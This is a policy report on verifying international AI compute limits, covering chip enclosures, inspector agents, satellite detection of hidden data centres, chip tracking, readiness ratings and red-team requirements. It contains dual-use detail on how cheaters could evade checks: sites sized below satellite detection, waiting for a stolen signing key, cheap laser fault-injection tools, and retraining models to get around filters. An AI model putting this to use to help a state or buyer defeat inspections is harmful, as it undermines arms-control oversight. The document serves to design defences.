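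Suppose one request in 10,000 is forbidden, and the inspector agent recognises half of the forbidden requests it reads but also flags one permitted request in 1,000. In a daily sample of 10,000 requests, the agent would flag an average of one forbidden request every two days and ten permitted ones every day. State A could then dismiss a real violation as another false alarm, which is an example of the attribution problem.

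Cankaya replies that the agents do not have to be perfect, only accurate enough to make cheating too risky. State A also has to keep its records for State B to examine again with better software, so a cheater would have to deceive future inspector agents as well as current ones. This is an advantage over a one-time inspection, but it helps only if State A still fears exposure by the time the cheating is discovered. Cankaya lists the agents' accuracy and their resistance to text written to mislead them as open problems.

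### Could the inspectors leak secrets?

The system brings State B's equipment, and perhaps its staff, into buildings that hold State A's most valuable secrets. Cankaya thinks leaks to the verifier must be limited more strictly than leaks to the prover. A few bits escaping from State A's servers may not matter, but the same leak from the evaluation environment could, because its programmable devices read State A's models and customer data, and one bit is enough to answer a yes-or-no question about a secret.

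For example, State B could deliberately cause a fault and convey one bit by whether a result appeared. Stealing a one-terabyte model this way would take 8 trillion faults, so the danger is that State B could steal particular facts. Cankaya proposes that the two states agree on a maximum number of faults and investigate if it is exceeded, but the paper does not specify the maximum.

Cankaya's other reply is that the evaluation environment could be as small as three server racks, which State A could guard far more closely than a whole data centre. To guard against dishonest inspectors, State A could insist on teams whose members come from different backgrounds and watch one another. Neither measure would stop inspectors from remembering what they saw, such as the site's layout or the number of machines.

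If every data centre has its own evaluation environment, no sensitive records have to leave the building, but State A has to guard many sites against State B. Sharing one environment among several data centres leaves fewer places to guard but requires State A's records to travel. Cankaya leaves the choice to the governments, which would have to decide how much leakage they could accept in exchange for evidence about their rival.

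## Does a mechanism's rating last, and does it carry over to a combination?

A manufacturer may rate an enclosure against the smugglers of 2026, but the enclosure will stay in service while smugglers acquire better tools. The rating also covers only the enclosure, whereas a verifier usually combines several imperfect mechanisms, hoping one will catch what another misses. That works only if the mechanisms do not all fail for the same reason and at least one is designed to find undeclared chips.

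### Cheaper laboratory tools

O'Gara and colleagues, citing research from 2020, report falling prices for scanning electron microscopes, which produce images of a chip's circuits, and focused ion beams, which can alter those circuits. Chip factories need similar techniques to find out why a chip has failed, so attackers benefit from progress that the industry pays for.

Prices for equipment that induces errors in a chip vary widely. *SoK* (2025), a survey of such attacks, gives these estimates:

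| Type of equipment | Low-cost version | High-cost version |
|---|---|---|
| Clock or voltage | $50 | $600 |
| Electromagnetic | $4,000 | More than $10,000 |
| Laser | $500 | More than $50,000 |

The price gap is largest for laser equipment. According to Tom's Hardware's *Hackers hope to democratize laser-based processor hacking*, a leading commercial system costs up to $150,000, but two researchers at the security company NetSPI designed one that anyone can build for less than $500. On RAND's scale, the commercial system requires an OC3 budget, while an OC1 budget covers the homemade one. In *How RayV Lite is Democratizing Laser Fault Injection*, NetSPI says that nation-states are no longer the only attackers who can afford such attacks.

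NetSPI is promoting its own tool, and a tool's price does not show which chips it can defeat. An attacker also needs skill and spare chips to practise on. O'Gara and colleagues add that chips are becoming harder to attack in one respect, because smaller features and more layers make a particular security circuit difficult to find. But inspectors will also struggle to find a weakness that someone planted in such a complex chip during manufacture.

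Cheaper tools change ratings against smugglers' customers and well-funded private groups, which were held back partly by having no laboratory, more than ratings against states, which could already afford the expensive versions. But if the tools become cheap enough, a state can also attack more chips. Suppose opening an enclosure costs $1 million today and the cost halves every year. After four years it would cost $62,500, and a state could open 1,000 enclosures for $62.5 million instead of $1 billion. The halving rate is invented, but a verifier has to assume some rate when deciding how long to trust an enclosure it cannot upgrade.

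### AI and software attacks

For software, researchers have measured how quickly one kind of attacker is improving. Epoch AI's *Are Mythos’ cyber capabilities overhyped?* (2026) reviewed the public evidence on Claude Mythos Preview, a model that Anthropic gave only to selected organisations in April 2026 because of its hacking ability. The review distinguishes finding a flaw from exploiting it, which means turning a known flaw into a working attack.

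Epoch AI combined about 15 benchmarks into an index to measure exploitation. On this index, Mythos Preview was about seven months ahead of the trend since early 2025, with a 90% confidence interval of 3 to 13 months. OpenAI's GPT-5.5 was two to three months ahead. Anthropic's next model of this type, Mythos 5, released in June, was modestly better than Mythos Preview.

The evidence on finding flaws is less clear. At 21 notable organisations, publicly recorded serious flaws were 142% above the 2025 baseline in April and 262% above it in May. But Anthropic had offered up to $100 million of free use to organisations searching for flaws, so some of the increase may reflect the extra spending. Earlier models were also already good at finding flaws. In curl, a heavily audited software library that other AI tools had already checked, Mythos Preview found one minor flaw and reported four that were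 not real.

Applying these results to compute verification takes some inference, because the benchmarks mostly test browsers, operating systems, web applications and simulated networks rather than chip firmware. The UK's AI Security Institute found a significant improvement on multi-step simulated attacks in *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities*. However, the journalist Quinn reported that the institute could not determine whether Mythos Preview could attack well-defended systems, and verification equipment is supposed to be well defended.

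Even so, ratings should expire sooner than before if they depend on software such as firmware checks, licensing programs or attestation services. Companies are the adversaries most likely to attack software first, so a regulator whose ratings assume that companies lack specialist hackers may soon have to revise them.

### Does AI help the defender more?

Defenders can use the same models, and can search their own code before releasing it. NVIDIA was in the first group to receive Mythos Preview for defensive use, according to Scientific American's *What is Mythos, Anthropic’s unreleased AI model*. The security company Palo Alto Networks reported that frontier models did the equivalent of a year's penetration testing in under three weeks. Epoch AI thinks Mythos Preview's main advantages in finding flaws are fewer false alarms and better judgement of which flaws are serious, both of which save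 defenders time.

A small device with a published design should benefit most, because both states could search all of its code for flaws with the best available models. O'Gara and colleagues also recommend formal verification, a mathematical proof that software behaves as specified, for the most critical components. A large commercial chip with millions of lines of supporting software is much harder to clear of flaws.

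Epoch AI expects that wide access to such models would force defenders to patch flaws much faster. This is harder in compute verification because an owner who is trying to cheat, unlike an ordinary customer, would rather keep the flaw. The verifier therefore has to compel the update, for instance by refusing to renew an operating licence without it. Under a treaty, each state would also want to examine the other's patch before installing it, which would leave the flaw open for longer. A flaw in a part of the chip that nobody can rewrite cannot be patched.

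### AI and physical attacks

Epoch AI's index does not measure physical attacks, so we can't use a seven-month lead in software exploitation to estimate how quickly someone could open an enclosure. There is older evidence that machine learning helps with at least one kind of physical attack. O'Gara and colleagues cite 2019 research in which learning-based methods defeated established defences against attackers who infer secrets from a chip's physical signals. Those methods were specialised programs, so we can't tell from their success how much a general-purpose model would help.

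A general-purpose model could plausibly help interpret microscope images or plan an experiment. Someone would still have to obtain the chips, operate the equipment and lose samples to failed attempts. The model could help more with secrecy than with speed, because replacing some of the specialists would leave fewer people who might reveal the work.

### When do several checks add up?

Suppose three checks each miss 20% of violations. If their failures are independent, 0.2 × 0.2 × 0.2 = 0.8% of violations get past all three. If they all fail for the same reason, they miss the same 20%, and the second and third checks add nothing.

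Real combinations usually fall between these extremes. In the table, each check still misses 20% of violations, but some of these misses come from a shared cause that disables all the checks at once, and the rest are independent.

| Chance that the shared cause disables every check | Violations missed by three checks | Violations missed by four checks |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 0.8% | 0.16% |
| 1% | 1.7% | 1.1% |
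| 5% | 5.4% | 5.1% |
| 10% | 10.1% | 10.0% |
| 20% | 20% | 20% |

With a 5% chance of shared failure, three checks miss almost seven times as many violations as independent checks would. Removing the shared cause would help far more than adding a fourth check, which would barely reduce the number of missed violations.

Whether shared failures matter depends on the adversary. Under the earlier deterrence condition, three checks that always fail together are still enough to deter a covert state that would lose as much from exposure as it hoped to gain. If an adversary would lose only a tenth of what it hoped to gain, the verifier needs a detection rate above 91%. Three checks reach that rate if they fail independently, but not if there is a 10% chance of a shared failure.

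The table also overstates the protection against an adversary who knows when the shared cause is present. State A could wait until it has stolen a signing key, for example, and then cheat with little risk from any check that relies on that key. The 5% then becomes the chance that State A gets such an opportunity, and once it does, the checks may catch almost nothing.

### What could make several checks fail together?

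Some shared causes are visible in the designs.

| Shared cause | What could fail together | How to separate the checks |
|---|---|---|
| A chip's private key | Its identity, location and workload reports | Physical inspection of the same chip |
| The licence provider's signing key | Every licence that the key can sign | Different keys, held by different organisations |
| One supplier | Secure boot, the activity log and the attestation service | A network tap or power meter from another supplier |
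| One inspection team | Seals, cameras and visits to the site | Separate teams that do not share staff or reports |
| One chip registry | Location checks, return requests and random inspections | Production and sales records from other sources |

TEE.fail broke NVIDIA's attestation through the Intel or AMD processor beside the AI chip. A buyer who counted the two products as separate protections from two companies would have overestimated their combined security.

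Mechanisms that depend on inspectors can fail together even if nobody bribes the inspection team. When a state expels foreign inspectors, it stops the seal checks and the interviews on the same day, and the cameras keep running only if the state allows it. Using separate teams protects against a dishonest or careless inspector but not against expulsion.

An adversary could also use a new AI model to defeat several layers within weeks of each other. This could happen even if different companies wrote the software for a licence, a network tap and a power meter, and the three programs share no flaws, because a single model might find a different flaw in each. Testing the layers one at a time would not reveal this risk. Testers would have to attack the whole combination with the tools an adversary would have.

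### Hidden chips

The registry is the most important shared cause of failure because most technical mechanisms cover only chips that carry them or sites where inspectors have installed them. Even three independent checks that caught 99.2% of violations on declared chips would not find a hidden site, so by the weakest-link rule State A would use one. Good results from the declared chips might also give other states false confidence.

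Koopmanschap and Barten split enforcement into keeping monitored chips from breaking the rules, bringing new chips under control, and finding existing chips outside that control. For each task, they look for the "enforcement breaking point", the amount of computing power below which a policy stops working. They conclude that finding hidden chips will fail first, because smaller sites are harder to distinguish from ordinary buildings.

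Koopmanschap and Barten compare eight treaty proposals, four of which set a strict limit on the operations in a training run: one at 10<sup>24</sup>, one at 10<sup>25</sup> and two at 10<sup>27</sup>. The table shows how long hidden sites of different sizes would take to reach each limit at 40% utilisation. The descriptions are theirs, and the times are calculated from an H100's speed of about 10<sup>15</sup> operations a second.

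| Size in H100-equivalents | How the site would look | Time to 10<sup>24</sup> | Time to 10<sup>25</sup> | Time to 10<sup>27</sup> |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | A 12-metre container with ordinary air conditioning | 10 months | 8 years | 790 years |
| 1,000 | A building with chillers like those of a hospital or supermarket | 1 month | 10 months | 79 years |
| 10,000 | A fairly small building with unusually large cooling equipment | 3 days | 1 month | 8 years |
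| 100,000 | A very large site, difficult but not impossible to conceal | 7 hours | 3 days | 10 months |

A hidden site of 1,000 H100-equivalents would be useless for breaking the highest limit but could break the lowest in a month. The proposal with the lowest limit also calls for monitoring clusters with as few as 16 H100s, which are far too small to find from above.

Limits may also have to fall as algorithms improve. If the computing power needed for a dangerous capability halved every year, a job that needs 100,000 H100-equivalents today would need 10,000 in a little over three years and 1,000 in under seven.

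### How small a site can a satellite find?

Koopmanschap and Barten put the limit of reliable satellite detection at about 10 megawatts, or roughly 10,000 H100-equivalents. They base this on one open study, in which a program classifying satellite images recognised every data centre above 10 megawatts and missed all four below. They acknowledge that a single study cannot establish the smallest detectable site, and that intelligence agencies may do better.

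There are also exceptions above the limit. Epoch AI's *Methodology* for its map of data centres notes that Amazon's standard buildings can hold tens of thousands of the company's Trainium chips but have no obvious cooling fans outside. Epoch AI expects this design to become less practical as chips are packed more densely.

Electricity records are of limited help. Between 335 and 1,325 data centres worldwide draw more than 10 megawatts, and cryptocurrency mines, smelters and paper mills have similarly steady demand. Between 10,000 and 30,000 data centres draw more than 0.1 megawatts, enough for about 100 H100-equivalents, and so do a huge number of other commercial buildings. A state could also generate its own power and leave no record with a utility.

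These estimates assume that nobody is trying to hide the site. If someone is, Koopmanschap and Barten cannot rule out hidden sites of 10,000 to 100,000 H100-equivalents, though they stress that this range is very uncertain.

### How much of the world's AI compute is accounted for?

Koopmanschap and Barten say that, of 20.2 million chips, 15.7 million had traced owners and Epoch AI had located 15%. Both figures need correcting or qualifying.

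The 15% is a share of a smaller total. In November 2025, Epoch AI had located about 2.5 million H100-equivalents at 13 American sites, out of roughly 15 million worldwide. The same sites would make up about 12% of 20.2 million. The 15% is also out of date. On 3 December 2026, Epoch AI estimated that its map covered 46% of global AI compute, with a 90% confidence interval of 30% to 79%. The map now includes 99 sites. Much of the compute that was "unlocated" in 2025 had therefore probably just not been mapped yet.

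The 20.2 million figure almost certainly counts H100-equivalents, not individual chips. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Owners Explorer* (2026) puts Google's share at about 5 million H100-equivalents, roughly a quarter of the world total, which implies a total of about 20 million.

"Traced" is also a strong word for the ownership figures. Epoch AI's *FAQ* says the figures are estimates from sales data, company disclosures, analysts' research and press reports. Nobody tracked the 15.7 million chips individually to their buyers, and the estimates do not cover which country the chips are in. Of the remaining 4.5 million, Epoch AI attributes 1.12 million to China and 3.36 million to "other" owners, including smaller cloud companies, businesses and national laboratories.

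Koopmanschap and Barten expect that further research could trace much of this remainder, leaving around a million chips unaccounted for. They treat that number as a rough upper bound on the largest hidden cluster. The bound is fragile because errors in the data can be as large as the bound itself. According to Epoch AI's *Changelog* (2026), an error involving Oracle's chips inflated the "other" category by around 1 million H100-equivalents until April 2026.

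A known first buyer may also have passed the chips on. Epoch AI's *Diversion and resale* (2026) estimates that smugglers brought 660,000 H100-equivalents into China by the end of 2025, with a 90% confidence interval of 290,000 to 1.6 million. Public allegations account for almost 300,000 of these, and Epoch AI thinks most smuggling probably goes undetected. Trade records give some independent support. Epoch AI's *Geopolitics of AI* reports that in 2024 and 2025, China recorded $3.8 billion of server imports from Malaysia, but Malaysia recorded only $0.6 billion of exports to China.

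Smuggled chips are probably spread among many buyers, so 660,000 H100-equivalents could be split across 660 sites of 1,000 each, all below the satellite detection limit. To train a model with them, a state would then have to gather enough chips in one place or find a way to train across several sites.

### Do tracked chips and monitored sites hold up better?

Koopmanschap and Barten expect chip tracking to keep working if the limit falls, because so few companies make the essential parts. AI chips depend on TSMC's factories and ASML's machines, only three companies make the memory the chips need, and TSMC dominates the packaging that joins the memory to the processors. Inspectors could follow each chip from the factory to a monitored site, whether a violation needs 100 chips or 100,000. In the worst case, governments could halt production at the few factories involved.

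If the limit fell far enough, less advanced chips might suffice, and a state might manage to build a secret factory. But the factory would still be larger and easier to find than the data centre it supplied, so Koopmanschap and Barten expect the search for hidden data centres to fail first. If tracking worked, the verifier would also have to search only once, for the chips that existed when the treaty began, because no new ones could be added.

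Export controls were supposed to keep advanced chips out of China, but hundreds of thousands of H100-equivalents were apparently smuggled in, which suggests that tracking chips is hard in practice. The proposed system would be stricter, since it would track every chip and presume that any transfer to an unmonitored site was forbidden. Still, Koopmanschap and Barten acknowledge that stealing 100 chips in transit is easier than stealing 100,000.

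Koopmanschap and Barten make a similar argument about gathering chips in monitored facilities. Because each chip is observed, a lower limit does not by itself weaken the system, although more people could break the rules and enforcement would cost more. Their analysis covers only specialised AI chips and leaves out consumer graphics cards, which might be enough to violate a sufficiently low limit.

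It also depends on checking every chip. Many of the cheaper methods check a sample or look for a gap in the totals, and these become unreliable when a violation is small relative to the fleet. If a violation needed 100 altered chips in a fleet of 20,000, 300 perfect random inspections would have a 78% chance of finding at least one. In a fleet of a million, the chance would be 3%. Compute accounting has the same weakness, since measurement error in the earlier example could hide the work of 2,300 chips in a cluster of 20,000. As the limit falls, a monitored facility keeps its rating only if inspectors can observe each chip continuously or switch off any they cannot observe.

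## Which mechanisms should be developed and deployed first?

Governments have to choose mechanisms before the evidence is complete. A regulator must decide what to require of the next shipment of chips, and states that may one day want a treaty must decide which research to fund now. The classifications of adversaries can guide both choices in five steps:

1. State the rule and the smallest violation that would matter.
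2. Name the likely adversary, what it would gain from cheating and what it would lose if exposed.
3. Decide whether detection is enough. It is if the expected penalty outweighs the gain and others would have time to respond. If not, the mechanism has to stop the chips from working.
4. List the mechanisms that this adversary would struggle to defeat, and check that together they cover every way of breaking the rule, including the use of hidden chips.
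5. Compare the remaining mechanisms by readiness, cost and intrusiveness.

Readiness comes last because a mechanism can be ready and still do nothing to restrain the adversary in question.

### Chips exported to a third country

Suppose a cloud company in a third country wants to buy 2,000 American AI chips for $60 million. The chips must stay in the data centre the company has declared, and the regulator decides that losing 200 of them would matter. The likely adversary is the buyer, acting for a customer elsewhere who cannot legally obtain the chips. If that customer pays 50% above the normal price, diverting the whole shipment would bring the buyer an extra $30 million.

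Whether detection is enough depends on the kind of company buying the chips. If inspectors later found the chips missing, an established business would keep its profit but might lose $100 million in fines and future sales, so the regulator needs a detection chance above 30% to deter it. A shell company might lose only $10,000, so even certain detection would not deter it. The regulator could demand a refundable deposit, but it would have to exceed $30 million, half the price of the chips.

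Customer checks therefore come first, because they help the regulator distinguish between the two kinds of buyer. For the established business, requests to return randomly chosen chips would be a cheap second step. A single request would expose the business if it had diverted every chip. If it had diverted 200, five requests would have a 41% chance of including a missing chip, far above the 3% needed to deter a gain of $3 million.

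Location checks based on signal delay could reveal a diversion sooner. According to the policy proposal *Conditional Export Controls on AI Chips*, chip makers could introduce these checks quickly because advanced chips already have the necessary functions.

If the regulator cannot rule out a shell company, it can refuse the sale or try to make diverted chips less useful by requiring an operating licence in firmware. However, the final customer might have a laboratory that could defeat the licence. According to the Center for AI Safety Action Fund's *The Chip Security Act*, a page supporting the bill now before Congress, the bill cannot be read as requiring a kill switch or any other mechanism that hinders a chip's operation. A regulator that wanted operating licences would therefore need another legal basis, such as conditions on individual export permissions.

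### A treaty between rival states

If State A and State B agree that neither will train a model with more than 10<sup>26</sup> operations, a violation would take about 8,000 H100s for a year, or 32,000 for three months, at 40% utilisation. The adversary is a state with its own laboratories, and cheating might give it a lasting military advantage. As long as it values the treaty, it has to cheat in secret, so detection can be enough if the other state learns of the violation in time to resume its own work.

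| How State A might cheat | What the states could use now | What could strengthen it later |
|---|---|---|
| Misdescribing a declared job | Interviews and whistleblowers | Re-execution on a cluster that both states guard |
| Running a hidden job at a declared site | Inspectors, cameras and power meters | Network taps or flexHEGs |
| Using a site it never declared | Intelligence, whistleblowers, satellite images and chip sales records | A registry that follows each chip from the factory to its destruction |

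Under the weakest-link rule, the states should start with mechanisms for detecting undeclared sites. A site with 8,000 H100s is just below the size that satellites can reliably find, so State A would probably prefer it to a closely watched cluster. Expensive monitoring of declared chips would add little until the states had accounted for most of the undeclared ones.

For two governments that fear losing an arms race, intrusiveness is a bigger obstacle than cost. They can afford cameras and meters, but each has to let the other's inspectors into buildings that hold its most valuable secrets. Using human sources avoids some of that exposure, though a state may resist letting foreigners question its staff.

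If the available mechanisms cannot support the rule, negotiators can return to the first step and choose another. Inspectors can more easily check how many chips a site holds, or whether they are switched off, than what the chips have computed. A treaty signed before the technical mechanisms are ready might therefore begin with limits on chips and add limits on training later.

### How ready are the mechanisms?

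Ansari offers the broadest comparison of readiness, consolidating proposals published from 2022 to 2026 into 20 mechanisms and rating them on a four-point scale. The scale is adapted from technology readiness levels (TRLs), which engineers use to describe how close an invention is to routine use.

| Rating | TRL | Meaning |
|---|---|---|
| Currently deployable | 7–9 | Production systems or functional prototypes exist |
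| Near-term | 4–6 | It needs engineering but no fundamental research |
| Requires R&D | 2–3 | It is technically plausible but has no working prototype |
| Speculative | 1 | It is a concept without a clear route to implementation |

Ansari then judges how well each mechanism suits four settings. The next table shows the best-suited mechanisms and how ready they are. Some appear in both columns because a simple version is available but a more secure one is not.

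| Setting | Deployable or near-term | Requires R&D or speculative |
|---|---|---|
| Domestic regulation | Cloud records, workload classifiers, customer checks, reporting rules for large training runs | Reports from trusted execution environments, hardware-enforced limits on training |
| Agreement between two states | Export controls, software location checks, controls on chipmaking supplies, commercial remote attestation | Attestation that withstands a state, remote disablement |
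| Treaty with an inspection body | Physical inspection, power monitoring, chip registries, controls on chipmaking supplies | On-chip metering, proof of training, flexHEGs, off-switches, joint approval of training runs |
| Industry self-regulation | Cloud records, cloud access controls, internal licensing policies | Reports from trusted execution environments |

Ansari concludes that the mechanisms treaties need most are the least mature. This is true of mechanisms that provide evidence of what chips have computed. On-chip metering would count a chip's operations, and proof of training would show that a particular process produced a particular model, but neither is ready. The gap between need and maturity is smaller for finding and counting chips, because inspectors, power meters and registries can all be deployed now or soon. This is another reason to begin a treaty with limits on chips.

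The ratings reflect one author's reading of the literature. Ansari did not test the mechanisms or survey experts. Where sources disagreed about a mechanism, Ansari chose the more cautious rating. Ansari also notes that secret work by companies or intelligence agencies may be further ahead.

A readiness rating also holds only for a particular adversary. Ansari rates workload classifiers as currently deployable when customers cooperate, but only as near-term when customers try to evade them. *Beyond Training* (2026), a taxonomy of ways to govern AI models already in use, similarly rates 15 mechanisms as currently deployable, but only if the company running the model cooperates and its users have no more than medium capability. Someone who can retrain the model can often train it to get around filters and other limits on its behaviour. Mechanisms that check which model is running resist this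 better, because retraining changes the model.

Ansari advises governments not to pass laws that depend on mechanisms that still need research, since nobody could enforce those laws. Governments could instead fund the research and start agreeing on common standards for chip registries, customer checks and hardware security. Those standards would take time to negotiate and would be useful whichever technical designs succeed.

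### Raising the standard in stages

CNAS recommends starting with firmware licences, then moving to tamper-evident chips and then to stronger hardware. This sequence matches protection to risk. A chip with only a firmware licence might be approved for sale to a low-risk buyer, while a sale to a riskier country would require a chip that had passed more demanding tests.

Chip makers would need a reason to pay for this work. CNAS suggests "advance export market commitments", in which the government promises companies access to certain foreign markets if they build specified security features. It could, for example, promise to relax its presumption against licensing exports to lower-risk customers in China. Export restrictions have cost chip companies a great deal of revenue, so the prospect of recovering some of it could persuade them to fund the research without public money.

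The same incentive could weaken the tests. A company that gains a market by passing would benefit from an easy test, though using independent testers would reduce this problem. A government that had promised access might be reluctant to withdraw it after someone found a flaw, so it would have to specify in the promise which failures would suspend exports.

*Conditional Export Controls on AI Chips* recommends staged deadlines for similar reasons. Chip makers would have to add location checks soon but would get more time for features that need years of research. A single early deadline might lead companies to ship weak versions of the harder features, and a single late one would deprive regulators of years of location data.

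CNAS adds that governments need not activate the features as soon as chips include them. Installing them early would let officials respond quickly to a crisis or a new treaty. However, a feature's defenses become outdated even while it is inactive, and a chip sold in 2028 might have to withstand the laboratory tools and AI models of 2033.

Ansari proposes a parallel sequence for institutions, from domestic rules to agreements between two states and then to a multilateral treaty, much as nuclear arms control developed. Registries and trained inspectors would carry over from one stage to the next, but evidence of security would not, because a system that had worked for years with law-abiding cloud companies would still be untested against a state.

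### What do the timelines measure?

Published estimates range from weeks to more than eight years, partly because they start and stop the clock at different points.

| Estimate | Clock starts | Clock stops | Time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cankaya's target for added equipment | The states decide to install a finished design | The equipment is in use | Weeks or months |
| Petrie and Aarne on a tamper-evident enclosure | A funded project begins | The enclosure is ready to deploy | 1–3 years |
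| CNAS on secure on-chip mechanisms | Leading companies begin intensive work | The security is adequate | 1.5–4 years |
| Ansari on the most critical mechanisms | Development begins | Enough chips carry them | 6 to more than 8 years |
| Petrie and Aarne on hardware built into AI chips | A manufacturer begins active work | Older chips no longer matter for frontier development | 3.7–7.9 years |

The last estimate has two parts. Petrie and Aarne allow 1 to 4 years for manufacturers to add the hardware to all leading chip designs, a rough figure because NVIDIA does not publish its design schedules. They then add 2.7 to 3.9 years for chips without the hardware to stop being useful in frontier development, based on an Epoch AI analysis of how quickly new generations displace old ones. If manufacturers had started in December 2026, the process would finish between August 2030 and November 2034.

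The second part depends on how fast the world's computing power grows. Suppose every new chip carries the hardware and nobody scraps an old one. After three years, unprotected chips will make up 12.5% of total computing power if the total doubles every year, and 35% if it doubles every two years.

Even when unprotected chips are a small share of the total, millions would still work, and State A needs only 8,000 of them for a year to break the limit in the example. The estimate of 3.7 to 7.9 years therefore suits a rule about the most advanced models, whose developers need more computing power every year. For a rule with a fixed limit, inspectors would have to keep track of old chips until they wore out or were destroyed.

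Ansari warns that slow development could miss the period when governments can require new features in AI chips because so few companies make them. Ansari assumes this advantage could erode by about 2032 in a pessimistic scenario or 2036 in an optimistic one. Work that began in December 2026 and took six to eight years would finish between late 2032 and late 2034, which is just too late in the pessimistic scenario but comfortably early in the optimistic one. The two dates rest on assumptions about foreign chip factories and training spread over many sites, so they are better support for starting early than for any particular deadline.

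### New chips or equipment for existing ones?

Petrie and Aarne compare four ways to add verification to AI chips.

| Option | Main advantage | Main disadvantage |
|---|---|---|
| Software that uses existing trusted execution environments | Outside companies can build it soon | The owner can simply run other software |
| Firmware updates | They can reach chips already in use and require a licence | The manufacturer has to sign them, and they depend on the chip's existing security |
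| Added hardware | It works with existing chips and relies less on their designers | An owner can separate it from the chip more easily |
| Hardware built into new chips | It offers the best security and access to data | It takes years and does nothing for existing chips |

Cankaya favours added equipment because a treaty may come before new chips do. This argument is strongest if states might reach an agreement within the next few years. Added equipment also covers the old chips that matter under a fixed limit. The network taps and other devices should use parts that are already mass-produced, since a new component would cause delays.

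Cankaya's target of weeks or months applies only to a finished design. Petrie and Aarne's estimate of one to three years for a tamper-evident enclosure, which is also meant for existing data centres, is therefore fairer to compare with their estimate for new chips. On that comparison, added equipment could arrive a few years before new chips have replaced the old ones.

Added equipment also needs people to guard it. Cankaya's system relies on continuous physical monitoring, which two states may accept at a limited number of large sites. Such monitoring would be much less practical for thousands of small buyers around the world. A chip with built-in protection could work there without a guard. Added taps also cannot stop an owner who no longer fears exposure.

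The two approaches can share much of the research. Petrie and Aarne, who would start with the network card, expect that designers could later adapt its circuits and software for other parts of the system. They estimate that a complete programme would cost $10 million to $100 million. Their figures for its four main projects total roughly 50 to 90 person-years, excluding the work of combining the results. Replacing four million H100s would cost $120 billion, more than a thousand times their highest estimate for the programme.

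Governments can pursue both approaches at the research stage. They could develop equipment, such as taps, to add to chips already in use, and ask manufacturers to reserve space for stronger protection in later designs. The choice becomes harder when governments start buying equipment, because a large order for taps could reduce the pressure to improve the chips.

### What should researchers work on first?

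Baker and colleagues list open problems in the technical layers of verification, chosen for being difficult, important and neglected. They left out technology that governments could easily abuse. One priority for on-chip features is finding a way to confirm that a finished chip matches its published design. Other problems on the list, discussed above, include interpreting recorded traffic, estimating how efficiently an honest data centre should run, and detecting false training records.

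They found that most of these problems received little or no attention in early 2025. Ordinary computer security assumes that at least some of the chip designer, manufacturer, cloud provider and user are honest, whereas a treaty has to guard against a government that directs all four. Funding was also small. Backers granted $4.1 million for flexHEG research in 2024 and announced an expected $2 million to $10 million for hardware-enabled mechanisms in 2025.

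*Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research* (Scher, 2026) uses a different rule. It examines how states could check a ban on certain AI research and sorts 28 mechanisms into four groups by target. Within each group, it ranks them by an informal judgement of their costs and benefits.

| Target | Number of mechanisms | Ranked first |
|---|---|---|
| Secret projects | 8 | Whistleblowers |
| Organisations that have declared themselves | 12 | AI systems that review code for banned research |
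| Use of declared chips | 5 | Reviewing training runs for new methods |
| Spread of dangerous models and knowledge | 3 | Preventing the development of AI that can automate AI research |

The change of rule affects which mechanisms matter. Baker and colleagues cover work that uses thousands of chips for months. Scher cites Barnett's finding that developers needed less than the capacity of eight H100s to develop about half of the new methods used in the leading models Llama 3 and DeepSeek-V3. Scher knows of no mechanism that could reliably find every cluster that small. Whistleblowers and intelligence services should therefore be the first priority against secret research. Scher considers hidden data centres the hardest problem.

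Monitoring large clusters could still help enforce a research ban. A secret project might develop a method on a few chips but need a large, monitored cluster to use it at full scale. Inspectors reviewing the training code there could notice the undeclared method. This would not catch a state that also had a large hidden cluster.

The two lists differ on lie detection. Scher suggests funding research into it as an extra check during interviews, although it ranks seventh of the eight mechanisms for finding secret projects. Baker and colleagues advise against developing it.

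Scher points out that a secret project currently needs both experts and computing power, but might need only computing power once AI systems can do the research. Whistleblower programmes are therefore worth setting up now, while there are still many potential whistleblowers. Technical checks that will not be ready for years are also worth funding, because there may be fewer potential whistleblowers by then.

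Some technical work is useful under almost any plan. Ansari's priorities include proof of training, Baker and colleagues' include tests for false training records, and Cankaya's system depends on rerunning recorded work. A reliable way to recognise false records would help all three. Enclosures are also widely useful, because both taps and new chips need protection from their owners. Research on a chip that two rival states could both trust is a riskier investment, because Cankaya's design is intended to work without one.

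### Deploy early or wait for stronger security?

Waiting for a mechanism that can resist a state would leave smugglers and careless companies unchecked. Such a mechanism may never be built, or nobody may be able to prove that it can resist a state. Deploying weaker mechanisms early would also show how often devices fail, how technicians work around them and how many false alarms inspectors can handle, all of which are hard to learn in a laboratory.

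The main danger is that officials will trust a weak mechanism too much. Suppose a country receives 10,000 chips a year and smugglers divert 20% of them, or 2,000. A new mechanism then halves the diversion rate to 10%. If this encourages officials to allow 30,000 chips a year, smugglers will obtain 3,000, which is 50% more than before, even though the mechanism worked as promised.

CNAS avoids this problem in its first stage by recommending firmware licences only for exports that officials already plan to allow. Other early uses could follow the same principle. A regulator can add a weak mechanism to existing checks, but should not relax those checks or approve riskier sales until tests support the change. Under a treaty, a state could install early network taps without dismissing its inspectors or reducing its intelligence work.

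False confidence can also slow research. Ansari warns that proposals that ignore determined adversaries may delay stronger alternatives, because a problem that seems solved attracts less money. It would help to have every approval expire, for example after two years, so that exporters would have to return with new test results.

Early deployment also gives adversaries more time to study the equipment. Baker and colleagues suggest publishing some details so that outsiders can find flaws, while keeping others confidential so that a cheater cannot prepare for every check. Confidentiality is harder to maintain under a treaty, since neither state will readily install a device whose workings the other keeps secret. The states could instead keep something outside the device confidential, such as the timing of inspections.

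### What should a red team have to show?

CNAS recommends that the US government pay for reports of flaws, beginning with a public prize for defeating the security features of today's AI chips. Baker and colleagues would start with pilot projects, then bring in world-class red teams, and only then manufacture in quantity. A red team is a group of specialists who attack a system with its owner's permission to find its weaknesses. Few people have the necessary skills, so it makes sense to save their time for designs that have already passed simpler tests.

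None of these proposals sets a pass mark. The requirements below follow from what would restrain each adversary.

| Before use in | Who should attack | What the test should measure |
|---|---|---|
| A pilot with willing companies | Outside software specialists | Obvious flaws, false alarms and disruption to repairs |
| Exports to riskier buyers | Independent teams that own the chips and can rent a laboratory | The cost of unlocking each additional chip |
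| A treaty with a state that fears exposure | Leading laboratories with design documents and replicas for practice | How often inspectors recognise tampering, and how often they accuse an honest owner |
| Enforcement against a state that does not fear exposure | The same laboratories, with no need to hide their work | The time and success rate per chip, and whether one flaw unlocks them all |

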